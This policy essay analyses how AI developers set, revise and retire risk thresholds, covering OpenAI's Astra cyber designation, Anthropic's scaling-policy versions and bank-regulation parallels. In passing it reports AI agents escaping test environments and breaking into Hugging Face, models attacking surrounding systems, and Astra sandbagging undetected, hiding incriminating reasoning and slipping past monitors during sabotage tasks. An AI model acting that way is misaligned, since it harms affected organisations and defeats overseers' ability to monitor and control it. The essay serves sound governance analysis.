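A developer can test more often without rushing if it doesn't repeat every test each time. OpenAI's 2025 framework separates automated tests, which the company runs on every covered model before release, from "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and attacks by experts. The automated tests take little enough effort to run monthly. An unexpected jump in their results, or a perfect score, could trigger a deep dive with a longer deadline.

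### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra tested OpenAI's review rules in the summer of 2026. The company was already dealing with containment failures. Its AI agents escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before August 7, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. One escape led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune reported that this incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated.

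OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI dates this pause to the incident at Hugging Face, so the Critical threshold did not cause it.

The finding about Astra came on the evening of August 6, after a few days of tests. The next day, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, paused part of the work on Astra, and extended monitoring to all the model's actions as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

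On August 18, OpenAI described the changes in more detail. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. When an alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold. OpenAI also wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to suit future models and the environments they operate in.

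OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the break-in to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

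The release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, paid subscribers would get the model over the following days. Advanced cyber work remained restricted. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework as of early December. The September 1 announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards from research through release. These documents may well become parts of a new framework, but the April 2025 thresholds still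 apply more than three months after OpenAI said the framework would change.

### Whether the threshold worked

OpenAI acted within a day of the warning, on incomplete evidence and before the model was on sale. It might have tightened security anyway after the break-in. But it introduced two measures specifically because of the Critical finding: the strictest security level for all Astra work, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and tests.

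It is less clear that OpenAI took the action the threshold required, which was to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. If this duty began on September 1, when OpenAI made the designation, no halt was needed because OpenAI already had the safeguards. But the duty may have begun on August 7, because OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In that case, a partial pause was not enough.

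On the first reading, the halt depends on the formal designation, so a company can avoid it by waiting to designate the model until the safeguards are ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed for this reason, and it was open about its suspicions from the start. Still, a framework could close this loophole by starting the halt when the company can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and ending it when new evidence rules that out or the safeguards are in place.

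The release also gave OpenAI a reason to review its safeguards again soon. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall.

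OpenAI relied on monitoring that reasoning as one of its protections when it released the model. If the trend continues, the same monitor will catch less in the next model, even if that model scores no higher on cyberattacks. A trigger based only on capability would not prompt a review in that case. OpenAI could add a trigger for the monitor itself, such as a review whenever the share of test sabotage it catches falls by a tenth.

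### A review that followed the crossing

OpenAI had intended a different order, writing in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It did not commit to doing so, and the framework made nobody responsible for checking whether an update was due. The framework's fast track for urgent risks speeds up the handling of a report, but not the revision of the thresholds.

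A shorter interval might not have helped. The yearly review was due by April 15, 2026, about two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity and almost four months before the warning about Astra. Whatever the review concluded, the published text stayed the same. OpenAI had another opportunity to revise the definition of Critical in May, when it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework, but that document's top cyber tier repeats the old wording almost exactly.

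OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. But the framework had not kept up with these changes, and nobody outside the company could tell what a Critical model would require until OpenAI had one. OpenAI then had to decide what would be enough while the release of a finished product depended on the decision. Constantin reported in August that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

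Under the rule that Anthropic adopted in 2025, a developer reconsiders its thresholds whenever it moves up to stronger safeguards. It therefore reviews the next level just after reaching the current one, when it should have the most time left. This rule would have started the work earlier at OpenAI, with a review in February. Bank supervisors get a similar head start when they raise the countercyclical buffer, because banks usually have up to a year to comply.

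Each review also needs to produce something specific, because reviewers who only have to decide whether the framework is still adequate can say yes and leave the next level's safeguards undefined. OpenAI could require each review to specify those safeguards, estimate how long they will take to build and forecast when a model will need them. If the forecast date comes before the safeguards can be ready, the company would know months ahead that it has to slow model development or build the safeguards faster.

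Such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm is expensive. OpenAI says its new security standards for research have already caused great cost and delays. But a developer that specifies its safeguards a year too early mostly loses staff time. It can keep training in the meantime and use the specification when a model reaches the threshold, though it will need to review it first.

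## Versions and change records

When a review leads to a new threshold, outsiders have to judge whether it fits the danger better or is just easier for the developer to meet. To do this, they need the old wording as well as the new, and an explanation of why the developer changed it.

### What a change record should contain

A change record should reproduce the old and new text in full, because a summary can leave out small changes that matter. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets its August and November versions side by side. The August version covered "risks to" public health, safety and society, and gave examples such as concentration of power. The November version covers "risks of significant harm" to them and omits the examples. Someone summarizing the changes might treat this as a minor edit, but a developer using the November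 wording could ignore smaller risks. METR also added a section for a changelog.

A change record needs separate entries for the reason for a change and the evidence supporting that reason. "The old test was too strict" is a reason, and laboratory results that show it are evidence. If the evidence is confidential, the developer can at least list what it is withholding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes such a list in a table, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

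The record should also give the date the change takes effect and the models each version covers. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold on July 8, 2026, so a model described as "below the threshold in July" may have been below the old threshold or the new one. Readers also need to know who approved the change and when, so they can tell whether the approvers had already seen a new model's test results.

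The most helpful addition to a change record would often be each recent model's classification under both the old and new texts. The table compares these requirements with the changelog entry for the July change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Entry | The changelog on the July 8 change |
|---|---|
| Old and new text | A description of the change; readers can compare the two documents themselves |
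| Reason | A paragraph on what should happen if AI progress is constant or slowing |
| Evidence | Issues that had "come up in discussion", without details |
| Date of effect | July 8, 2026 |
| Approval | Nothing on this change; the policy has a general rule that the board approves changes |
| Models under each version | Nothing |
| Effect on recent models | Nothing |

Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists each former goal with its original wording, the date Anthropic set it, its target date and its outcome. One goal from February 2026 was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the current list 13 days later.

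METR applies a similar standard to its own work. When Anthropic planned corrections to its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences.

### Clarifying, tightening and loosening

A change tightens a threshold if the new text covers models that the old text left out and drops none. It loosens the threshold if it drops models and adds none. If every possible model is classified as before, the change is a clarification.

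Some changes widen a threshold in one respect and narrow it in another. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help an attacker cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, which brings in more models. But a model must now also be able to replace scarce experts, which excludes some that were previously covered.

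People can also disagree about a label because the old text could be read in two ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The phrase could refer to researchers' productivity or to the overall pace of progress.

The two readings are far apart. In Anthropic's illustration, where doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter about equally. With the same computing for experiments, labor then has to rise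 by the square of the speed-up:

3² = 9

On the productivity reading, AI would meet the threshold by making researchers twice as productive, but on the overall pace reading it would have to make them about nine times as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Anthropic chose the overall pace reading in April, which it could reasonably call a clarification, though a reader who had assumed productivity could reasonably call it a loosening.

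Anthropic's descriptions of that update differ slightly. On its website, Anthropic called the changes minor and wrote that they did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, it described them as mostly clarifications but wrote that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

The difference was larger for version 2.1, in March 2025. The website described "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds required stronger safeguards. The changelog also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not naturally come in such levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise may be a sensible replacement, but dropping the deadline was more than a clarification.

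A developer should therefore label each change separately, not the version as a whole. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy made five changes. Three loosened the policy. They narrowed a research threshold, gave access to fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and allowed reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. A fourth tightened the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it redacts something. The fifth lets several outside reviewers each review part of a report. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although it means no single reviewer has to see the whole report.

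### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic doesn't sort its changes by direction, so the last column is a judgment based on the texts and changelogs.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Threshold for AI research added; several numerical rules removed | Both |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Weapons threshold for state programs added; research threshold split in two; commitment on future tests dropped | Both |
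| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry; risk reports added | Both |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Research threshold redefined; freedom to pause made explicit | Disputed |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
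| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Both |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; rules for risk reports changed | Mostly looser |

Anthropic's first version lasted almost 13 months. After the rewrite in February 2026, the company issued four updates in 19 weeks. Frequent updates can be a good sign, since they show that somebody is checking the text, but they also make it hard for outsiders to keep up.

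Anthropic keeps the old versions online. In May 2026, its website also had redlines, which mark every insertion and deletion, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly useless, because almost every line would be marked. A developer could instead publish a table that lists each old commitment beside its replacement and marks those without one.

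### The automated-research threshold

Version 2.1 had two thresholds for AI research. The lower, AI R&D-4, concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The changelog records no change to either threshold in Version 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. Anthropic measured this on the world's most capable model, whoever built it.

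Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two ways of meeting the threshold that Anthropic still uses. The threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's research staff, or if automation plausibly helps progress reach double "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions".

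Version 3.4 added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. If p is the current pace, c the pace expected without AI and f the fastest earlier pace without AI, the two tests of speed are:

Version 3.1: p ≥ 2c

Version 3.4: p ≥ 2c and p ≥ 2f

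Anthropic's version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to it.

The following cases use invented figures, with 1 as the average pace from 2018 to 2024. They assume that AI accounts for any difference between the current pace and the pace expected without it, and that version 3.0 refers to overall progress.

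| Case | Pace now | Expected without AI | Fastest earlier pace without AI | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Companies buy far more computing power | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI speeds up a field that was already fast | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI triples the pace | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

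The first case was Anthropic's main reason for the July change. In that case, the pace of progress stays constant only because AI offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have halved it. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. If other factors keep slowing progress, AI's contribution may only keep the pace steady.

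This makes sense if the danger is the speed of progress. But Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold also include logging all critical AI development work and searching the logs for signs of sabotage by AI systems. Those precautions are useful whenever AI does much of the research, even if progress is slow, and in the first case half of all progress depends on AI. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers some of the risk of sabotage, but Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is mainly to report on the risk.

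The third case is a more serious problem for the new wording. AI has doubled the pace, and the field is moving more than twice as fast as its historical average. Version 3.4 doesn't count this as a crossing, because an earlier boom without AI had reached 1.5 times that average, which raises the requirement to 3 times. The faster the field moved before AI began to help, the more AI has to add before the safeguards apply.

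The definition affects other parts of the policy too. The policy requires an outside review if a significantly redacted risk report covers a model past this threshold. Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay development also depend on the threshold. A narrower threshold postpones these duties, which is another reason to list the clauses that depend on a definition whenever it changes.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and almost immediately applied to a close case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. The report has a section on the new threshold, so Anthropic did not hide the change. According to Zinner, the report put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had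 not been crossed. With a result so close to 2, the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold was crossed. The public figures don't show whether the wording in force on July 7 would have led to a different conclusion.

By November 6, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The doubled pace METR found meets the second test of speed only if no earlier extended period without AI was faster than METR's baseline.

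Anthropic announced the crossing four days later in a securities filing. In its first filing, on October 26, it had stated that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold. It dropped that statement from the November 10 filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the changelog would have missed the most important event in the threshold's history. A change record should therefore include crossings as well as new wording.

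Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The policy requires a delay after a model crosses a threshold only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Changes made just before they bind

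The most disputed change in Anthropic's record was to a safeguard rather than a threshold. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 amended a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard.

The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic had to protect its models against theft by other employees. The new footnote excludes any insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic still has to protect against employees without such access.

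Anthropic argued that theft by insiders was a minor part of the risks the standard addresses. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that risk. For automated research, it saw the main danger as sabotage inside the company by the AI system itself.

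Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, because Anthropic had not said how many people had such access. He pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against its own staff may not be protected against criminals either. He also thought a stolen model could spread widely and become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of it. Above all, he objected to lowering a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

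Anthropic's argument about weapons is plausible for an attacker who only wants answers from a chatbot, but weaker for organized criminals, whom the standard still covers and who could use an employee's access. The missing number of employees who can get access also matters. At a company with 1,000 employees, the new footnote excludes 5% of the staff if 50 can get access and half if 500 can. Anthropic could have published a rough percentage without helping a thief.

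The timing makes the reason harder to assess. Eight days before a release, a company has a good idea of what its security can do, but the changelog doesn't disclose whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. If Anthropic would have met it, saying so would have answered much of the criticism. If not, the policy already allowed the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy to approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and share the plan with the board. That would have left the standard in place and recorded the shortfall.

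In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below the line. He would still like them to honor the threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count. This will sometimes waste money on a harmless model, but if a developer makes an exception whenever it feels sure, outsiders can't tell good exceptions from bad ones.

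Anthropic's rules now allow changes without advance notice. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before a change took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish the update on the same day.

### How EU banks change their risk models

Banks have the same reason to change a measurement that is about to cost them money. A 2014 European Commission regulation requires banks to sort each change to their credit risk models by how much it would reduce risk-weighted assets. Changes that cause larger reductions need the supervisor's permission.

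| Reduction in risk-weighted assets | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 15% for the loans covered by the model, or 1.5% for the whole group's credit risk | Get permission first |
| At least 5% for the loans covered by the model | Notify the supervisor two months before the change |
| Smaller, or an increase | Notify the supervisor afterward |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €8 billion come from a mortgage model. A change to the model that lowers the €8 billion figure by 3% saves the bank about €19 million of capital at the 8% minimum, and the bank can report the change afterward. A 10% reduction saves €64 million and requires two months' notice. A 20% reduction saves €128 million and requires permission.

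These percentages apply only to reductions, so a bank can usually become more cautious without waiting. The regulation also lists kinds of change that need permission or advance notice regardless of size, such as certain changes to the definition of default. The bank measures the effect of a model change by applying the old and new models to the same loans on the same date, so that changes in its customers don't distort the comparison.

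Banks could try to avoid the limits by splitting a large change into several small ones. Four successive reductions of 4.9% lower the result by 18.2% in total, since 0.951⁴ ≈ 0.818, but each stays below the level for advance notice. The regulation forbids such splitting. When a bank is unsure which category applies to a change, it must choose the stricter one.

The paperwork a bank files to request permission for a change, or to give advance notice of one, covers most of what a change record for an AI threshold needs. It includes the reason for the change, its date, the loans affected, the independent validation report, proof of internal approval, the effect on risk-weighted assets, and the old and new version numbers.

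### A similar rule for AI thresholds

AI thresholds have no equivalent of risk-weighted assets, so a regulator would need another way to measure a change's effect. The regulator could compare how the old and new texts treat the same set of models, including those a developer is about to release. Few models have come close to the highest thresholds, so the set should also contain invented cases like the four above. For a change to a safeguard, the regulator would measure which protections a current or planned model would lose.

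| Effect of the change | Requirement | Likely example from Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| A current or planned model would lose a safeguard or avoid a duty | Independent approval first | Insider footnote, May 2025 |
| Only an invented case would do so | Two months' public notice, with evidence | Research threshold, July 2026, if no actual model was affected |
| None would, or the change only adds duties | Record it on the day it takes effect | New powers for the Trust, April 2026 |

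The regulator would have to choose the cases, because a developer could leave out those that embarrass it. The regulator would also need to see confidential plans for new models to put a change in the right row. To prevent developers from splitting a change into small updates, it could compare each new version with both the last one and the one in force a year earlier. Four small updates in 19 weeks would then count together.

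AI changes quickly enough that a developer may need to replace a bad threshold before a two-month notice period ends. It could apply the new threshold immediately if it also kept the old one in force until the period ended and held each model to the stricter of the two. Anthropic could have done this with its threshold for novel weapons, because the new wording covered some models that the old wording did not, and excluded others that the old wording covered. The developer would have to test against both thresholds during the notice period, but it could close a dangerous gap immediately without releasing any model from its safeguards before the period ended.

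## Retiring a threshold

Sometimes a threshold should go altogether. Retirement is the deliberate removal of a threshold, with or without a replacement.

Raising a threshold keeps the duty for anyone above the new level but removes it for anyone between the old level and the new one, as retiring the threshold would. A large increase therefore needs the same justification as retirement. Replacing a threshold means retiring it and adding a new one, and people judging the replacement need to know which cases the new threshold misses. A threshold can also lapse because people stop applying it, or because it is left out when the text is rewritten and no one has to defend its removal.

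Promises about testing can lapse in the same way. In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 version no longer requires such tests, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of that version, the company had already ignored the promise.

### Grounds for retirement

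One good reason to retire a threshold is that evidence has refuted its theory of harm. Suppose a developer sets a threshold for models that can explain a certain chemical synthesis, and laboratory trials then show that people given a perfect explanation still fail at a step that takes years of practice. The developer can then retire the threshold, provided it records why, because the theory would hold again if a later model could coach people through that step by video.

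Having a better measure is another good reason to retire a threshold. The developer can run both measures for a while to check that the new one catches every dangerous model the old one caught.

A threshold is also unnecessary once its safeguard applies to every model. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 version kept only the top two. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that the lower two arguably did nothing, since every model was at least Low and OpenAI could release Medium ones. He still misses them because they let outsiders compare models that were far below High. Retiring a threshold for this reason also carries a risk, because if the developer later withdraws the universal safeguard, no threshold will require it for the models that need it most. A developer could prevent this by stating, when it retires the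 threshold, that it will reinstate the threshold if it withdraws the safeguard.

### Autonomous replication at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to acquire money and computers, copy itself onto those computers and get around obstacles without human help. A model that reached the threshold would have needed the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and reaching that checkpoint did not trigger those safeguards.

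Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats. It now believed that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. This reason is closest to the first ground but weaker, because Anthropic had no worked-out theory of harm to refute. Its changelog also cites no test or analysis to support the new belief. Still, demoting the threshold to a checkpoint was reasonable for a placeholder, because the checkpoint kept a warning in place while the company learned more.

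Anthropic later removed the checkpoint from its policy as well, but did not mention this in the changelog entry for the February 2026 rewrite or in the announcement. By then leading models could probably do most tasks of that length, so the checkpoint would have had to be raised to be useful. But Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, below the one for automated research, and the checkpoint had been a threshold of that kind.

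### The end of predefined safety levels

In the same rewrite, Anthropic retired the structure of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, into which it had grouped its safeguards. The old policy specified requirements for two levels beyond current capabilities. According to Williams and Freund, the new one does so only for the next level. Anthropic keeps the ASL names for protections already in use. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover.

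That appeals to the second ground, a better measure, and Anthropic's experience partly supports it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how the push for ASL-3 security focused on a few controls, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. He worries that the company underinvested in many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

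An outsider can check a list, though, while an argument needs someone to judge whether it is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It also says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for outside review of its own risk reports. So it retired the old measure before anyone was in place to apply the new one. The loss was limited because Anthropic had never properly defined the higher levels.

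The rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological threats, along with references to cyberattacks, which had never had a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy, but they suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. If it did, it could have said so and given its evidence. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks.

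### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked persuasion. A model was Critical if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In April 2025, the company removed the whole category.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify, but did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

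The timing drew suspicion because the old framework barred the release of any model rated above Medium, and OpenAI had been rating its newest models Medium for persuasion. But other categories had reached that limit too. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, Medium in all four tracked categories. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming.

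Others defended the removal. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise critical of the company, also endorses the removal. It treats models that manipulate or deceive as a greater concern than the shifts in people's opinions that OpenAI had been measuring.

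Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the last criterion because people can usually correct a false belief later. He objects that people may not want to undo the harm once a model has persuaded them, which would make it irremediable in practice. His objection is strong at the old Critical level, where a model could convince almost anyone, including the staff who decide whether to switch it off. It is weaker for ordinary propaganda, which investigators can often trace to particular accounts.

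The third ground therefore applies to only part of the change. OpenAI's campaign rules and monitoring cover all its models, however persuasive they are, so a threshold for ordinary political persuasion added little. But the old framework would have stopped OpenAI from developing a model further at the Critical level, and the new arrangements would not. OpenAI could have retired the lower levels and kept the top one.

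OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, in its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks but describes tiers only for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because of the field's "nascency", although it had published four levels for persuasion in 2023. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is a fair point about influence campaigns. Google DeepMind (2025) took a different view of what developers can measure. It added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, and based it on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

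### The federal 10^26 threshold

The United States once had a national compute threshold. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests.

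President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, which also ended the threshold. The administration objected to the whole order as a burden on innovation and made no finding about the threshold itself. Nobody showed that reporting was useless, proposed a better measure or applied the duty to every model.

The threshold had hardly been tested by then, since no publicly known model had exceeded 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. In February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times that amount. The government therefore dropped the reporting requirement at about the time the first reports would have arrived. California adopted the same number that September in SB 53, but attached different duties to it.

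A fall in the compute needed for a given capability could have justified revising the threshold, but only downward, and a lower threshold would have covered more models.

### The $50 billion threshold for US banks

Congress changed its threshold for large banks more deliberately. After the 2007–2009 crisis, it had required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks faced tougher rules on capital and on liquidity, meaning cash and assets they can quickly sell, and had to undergo stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe downturn.

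Critics thought $50 billion was too low because many banks of that size mainly took deposits and made loans, and seemed unlikely to threaten the whole financial system if they failed. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. The Fed used that discretion sparingly. Its 2019 "tailoring" rule sorted large banks into four categories and gave most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion the lightest requirements.

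Silicon Valley Bank, or SVB, lent to technology startups and their investors. In 2015, its chief executive urged Congress to raise the threshold. SVB had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, just above the old threshold, and about $209 billion at the end of 2022. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so the customers who held them had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

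On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on March 10.

### What the Federal Reserve blamed

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The Fed blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that its own supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

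Barr's fourth cause of SVB's failure was the tailoring rule, together with a shift toward less assertive supervision. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review as concluding that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The review calculated that, under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

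American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, which defends the change, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but replaces the fourth cause with inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. Higher rates did cause the losses, but they affected every bank, and Congress had created the stricter rules so that large banks could survive such shocks. A better argument for the change is that the Fed's stress tests at the time assumed falling rates, so testing SVB earlier might not have exposed the problem.

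In a separate report, the Fed's inspector general listed root causes such as a failure to fit supervision to SVB's main risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that the list did not include a less assertive culture.

Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned another review from an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justified this by describing the first review as rushed, narrow and done by internal staff. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution also supported an outside review and told American Banker that Barr's had omitted material facts.

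Starling's initial findings came out in September 2026. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that supervisors knew, or should have known, about key weaknesses by March 2022. They were slow to act because they wanted to be certain first and nobody was sure who could decide. The review found that neither the 2018 framework nor orders from the previous vice chair had caused the delay. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) notes that these findings mainly assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews.

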